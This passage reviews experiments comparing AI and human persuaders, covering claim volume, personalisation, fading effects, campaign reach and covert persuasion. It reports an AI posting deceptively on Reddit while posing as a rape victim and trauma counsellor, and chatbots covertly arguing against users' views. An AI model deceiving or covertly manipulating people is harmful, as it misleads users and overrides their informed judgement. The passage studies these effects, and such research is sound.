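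| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while its other leads come from all three experiments together. Four of the debaters were former world champions, and as a group they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. Coaching improved their effect by only one point, which was not statistically significant. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

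Salvi and colleagues had suggested this kind of test, with competitive debaters and people from political campaigns, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. The results make it more plausible that GPT-4 beat ordinary people in 2024, but they do not confirm the size of its lead, because most of the models were newer and wrote far longer messages.

### Why AI has the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can supply. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted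 it less well. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

The amount GPT-4 wrote does not readily explain the EPFL result. GPT-4 was limited to a sentence or two at each stage, which made it closer to the restricted AI than to the unrestricted one. The restricted AI still matched the coached debaters, who had about twice the effect of ordinary online workers. An AI limited to short messages may therefore lose its lead over experts but keep one over the kind of people EPFL recruited. This comparison is indirect, because the ordinary workers and the restricted AI were in separate experiments. The EPFL debates are public, so researchers could count the claims in them and see whether GPT-4 fitted more facts into fewer words.

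Another possible explanation for the AI's advantage is that it uses more emphatic language. This helped to account for its lead in the trivia experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, however, the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did and was still more persuasive.

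People may also behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them saw little point in trying to persuade an AI because they thought it could not really hold an opinion.

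This could have helped GPT-4 at EPFL, where about three in four of its opponents recognised it, but two things count against it as the main explanation. The debate format required everyone to write a rebuttal, whatever they thought of their opponent. And when Salvi and colleagues adjusted for whether participants believed they had faced an AI, personalised GPT-4 still had 70.2% higher odds than the human baseline (interval +17.8% to +146.0%). The adjustment is imperfect because being persuaded may have influenced that belief.

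### Does personal data give the advantage?

The EPFL comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data has been inconclusive since the researchers corrected it, so the case for personalisation depends mainly on other experiments. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found messages GPT-4 had fitted to the reader no more persuasive than its generic ones. But it also cites a study by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which choosing messages by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message.

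The most precise estimate appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They added the person's initial opinion, and the reasons given for it, to the model's prompt.
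- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

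The EPFL study could not have detected a gain as small as the one in the *Science* study, which was 0.43 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With 150 people in each GPT-4 condition and the preprint's standard deviation of 1.18, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is about 0.14 points on EPFL's five-point scale. That is equivalent to 3.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, eight times the gain in the *Science* study. The two studies don't contradict each other, since a very small benefit fits easily inside EPFL's corrected interval.

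*Tailored Truths* is weak evidence either way. Timm and colleagues had 33 people argue for their own opinions against GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The plain version moved people towards its side in 43% of debates and the personalised version in 34%, each with a margin of error of about 17 points. The personalised version spent much of its space on empathy and on restating the participant's opinion, which left less room for facts. The most successful version, at 51%, combined personal data with invented statistics and had three copies of the model plan each reply together, so it is unclear which of these helped.

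Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One version tailored the information it gave, and the other appealed to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claims, with no significant difference between them. This is evidence against the idea that appeals to values are especially persuasive, but not against tailoring in general, because both versions answered each participant's specific claim.

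Personal data may add so little partly because a chatbot can already tailor its replies to what the other person has just written. In the *Science* study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

### From debates to real life

Salvi and colleagues list four limitations of their experiment but could test only one of them, the random assignment of sides, with their own data. When they repeated the analysis using only opponents who argued for what they already believed, personalised GPT-4 still had 122.8% higher odds than people (P = 0.03). The confidence interval runs from +6.2% to +367.3%, so this doesn't show that the true advantage is larger than the original 81.2%, but the assigned sides are unlikely to explain the whole result.

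The other three limitations (the fixed debate format, the time limits and the paid recruits) more directly affect ecological validity, or how closely the experiment resembles the situations people want to apply it to. Real online conversations have no set stages, and the people in them are not knowingly taking part in an experiment.

Some later experiments come closer to real decisions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a 2025 study in *Nature* conducted during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates, and these conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video adverts do. As in the British experiments, the AI seemed to persuade people through facts and evidence.

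In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations, and the researchers also call the stakes low. Still, participants were giving away real money, which is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale.

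Most of these effects fade. The EPFL researchers measured opinions only immediately after the debate. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

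### The problem of getting a hearing

Researchers can pay people to sit through a conversation, but campaigns usually can't. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. The costs fit this view. Timm and colleagues paid less than half a cent to generate each of their most elaborate debates. But Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the expense of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but modest saving for a campaign.

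Tadepalli found the same obstacle in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. If everyone who replied moved by 13 points, about what AI achieved in the British experiments, the average shift among all the voters targeted would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, and most of that would probably fade. In a real campaign, people also hear from the other side, which can use the same models.

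Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that AI persuasion did not sway voters. But seeing an AI-generated advert is different from talking with an AI, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations reached a sizeable real audience, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

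Successful covert influence would be hard to detect. Timm and colleagues treat the number of operations that companies report as a minimum, because companies may miss some or not disclose them, and anyone can run a downloadable model without supervision. The lack of known cases is therefore only moderate evidence that there are few.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, avoided this problem by testing covert persuasion in an experiment. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation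 moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is 1 percentage point compared with 21.

This is the best evidence so far on how well results like EPFL's apply to everyday chatbot use, because it tested both situations on the same issue. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The experiment covered only one policy and a chatbot that waited for an opening. A pushier chatbot might persuade more people or just annoy them. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if a very popular chatbot argued for the same side with every user.

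Researchers in Zurich got a much more alarming result when they secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share opinions and invite others to challenge them. According to Linch, the AI ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. It also lied freely, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. Linch calls it unethical but thinks the lies made it more realistic, since people who misuse AI will not follow research ethics either. That is a fair point about deception, but the forum's users had invited challenges, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.
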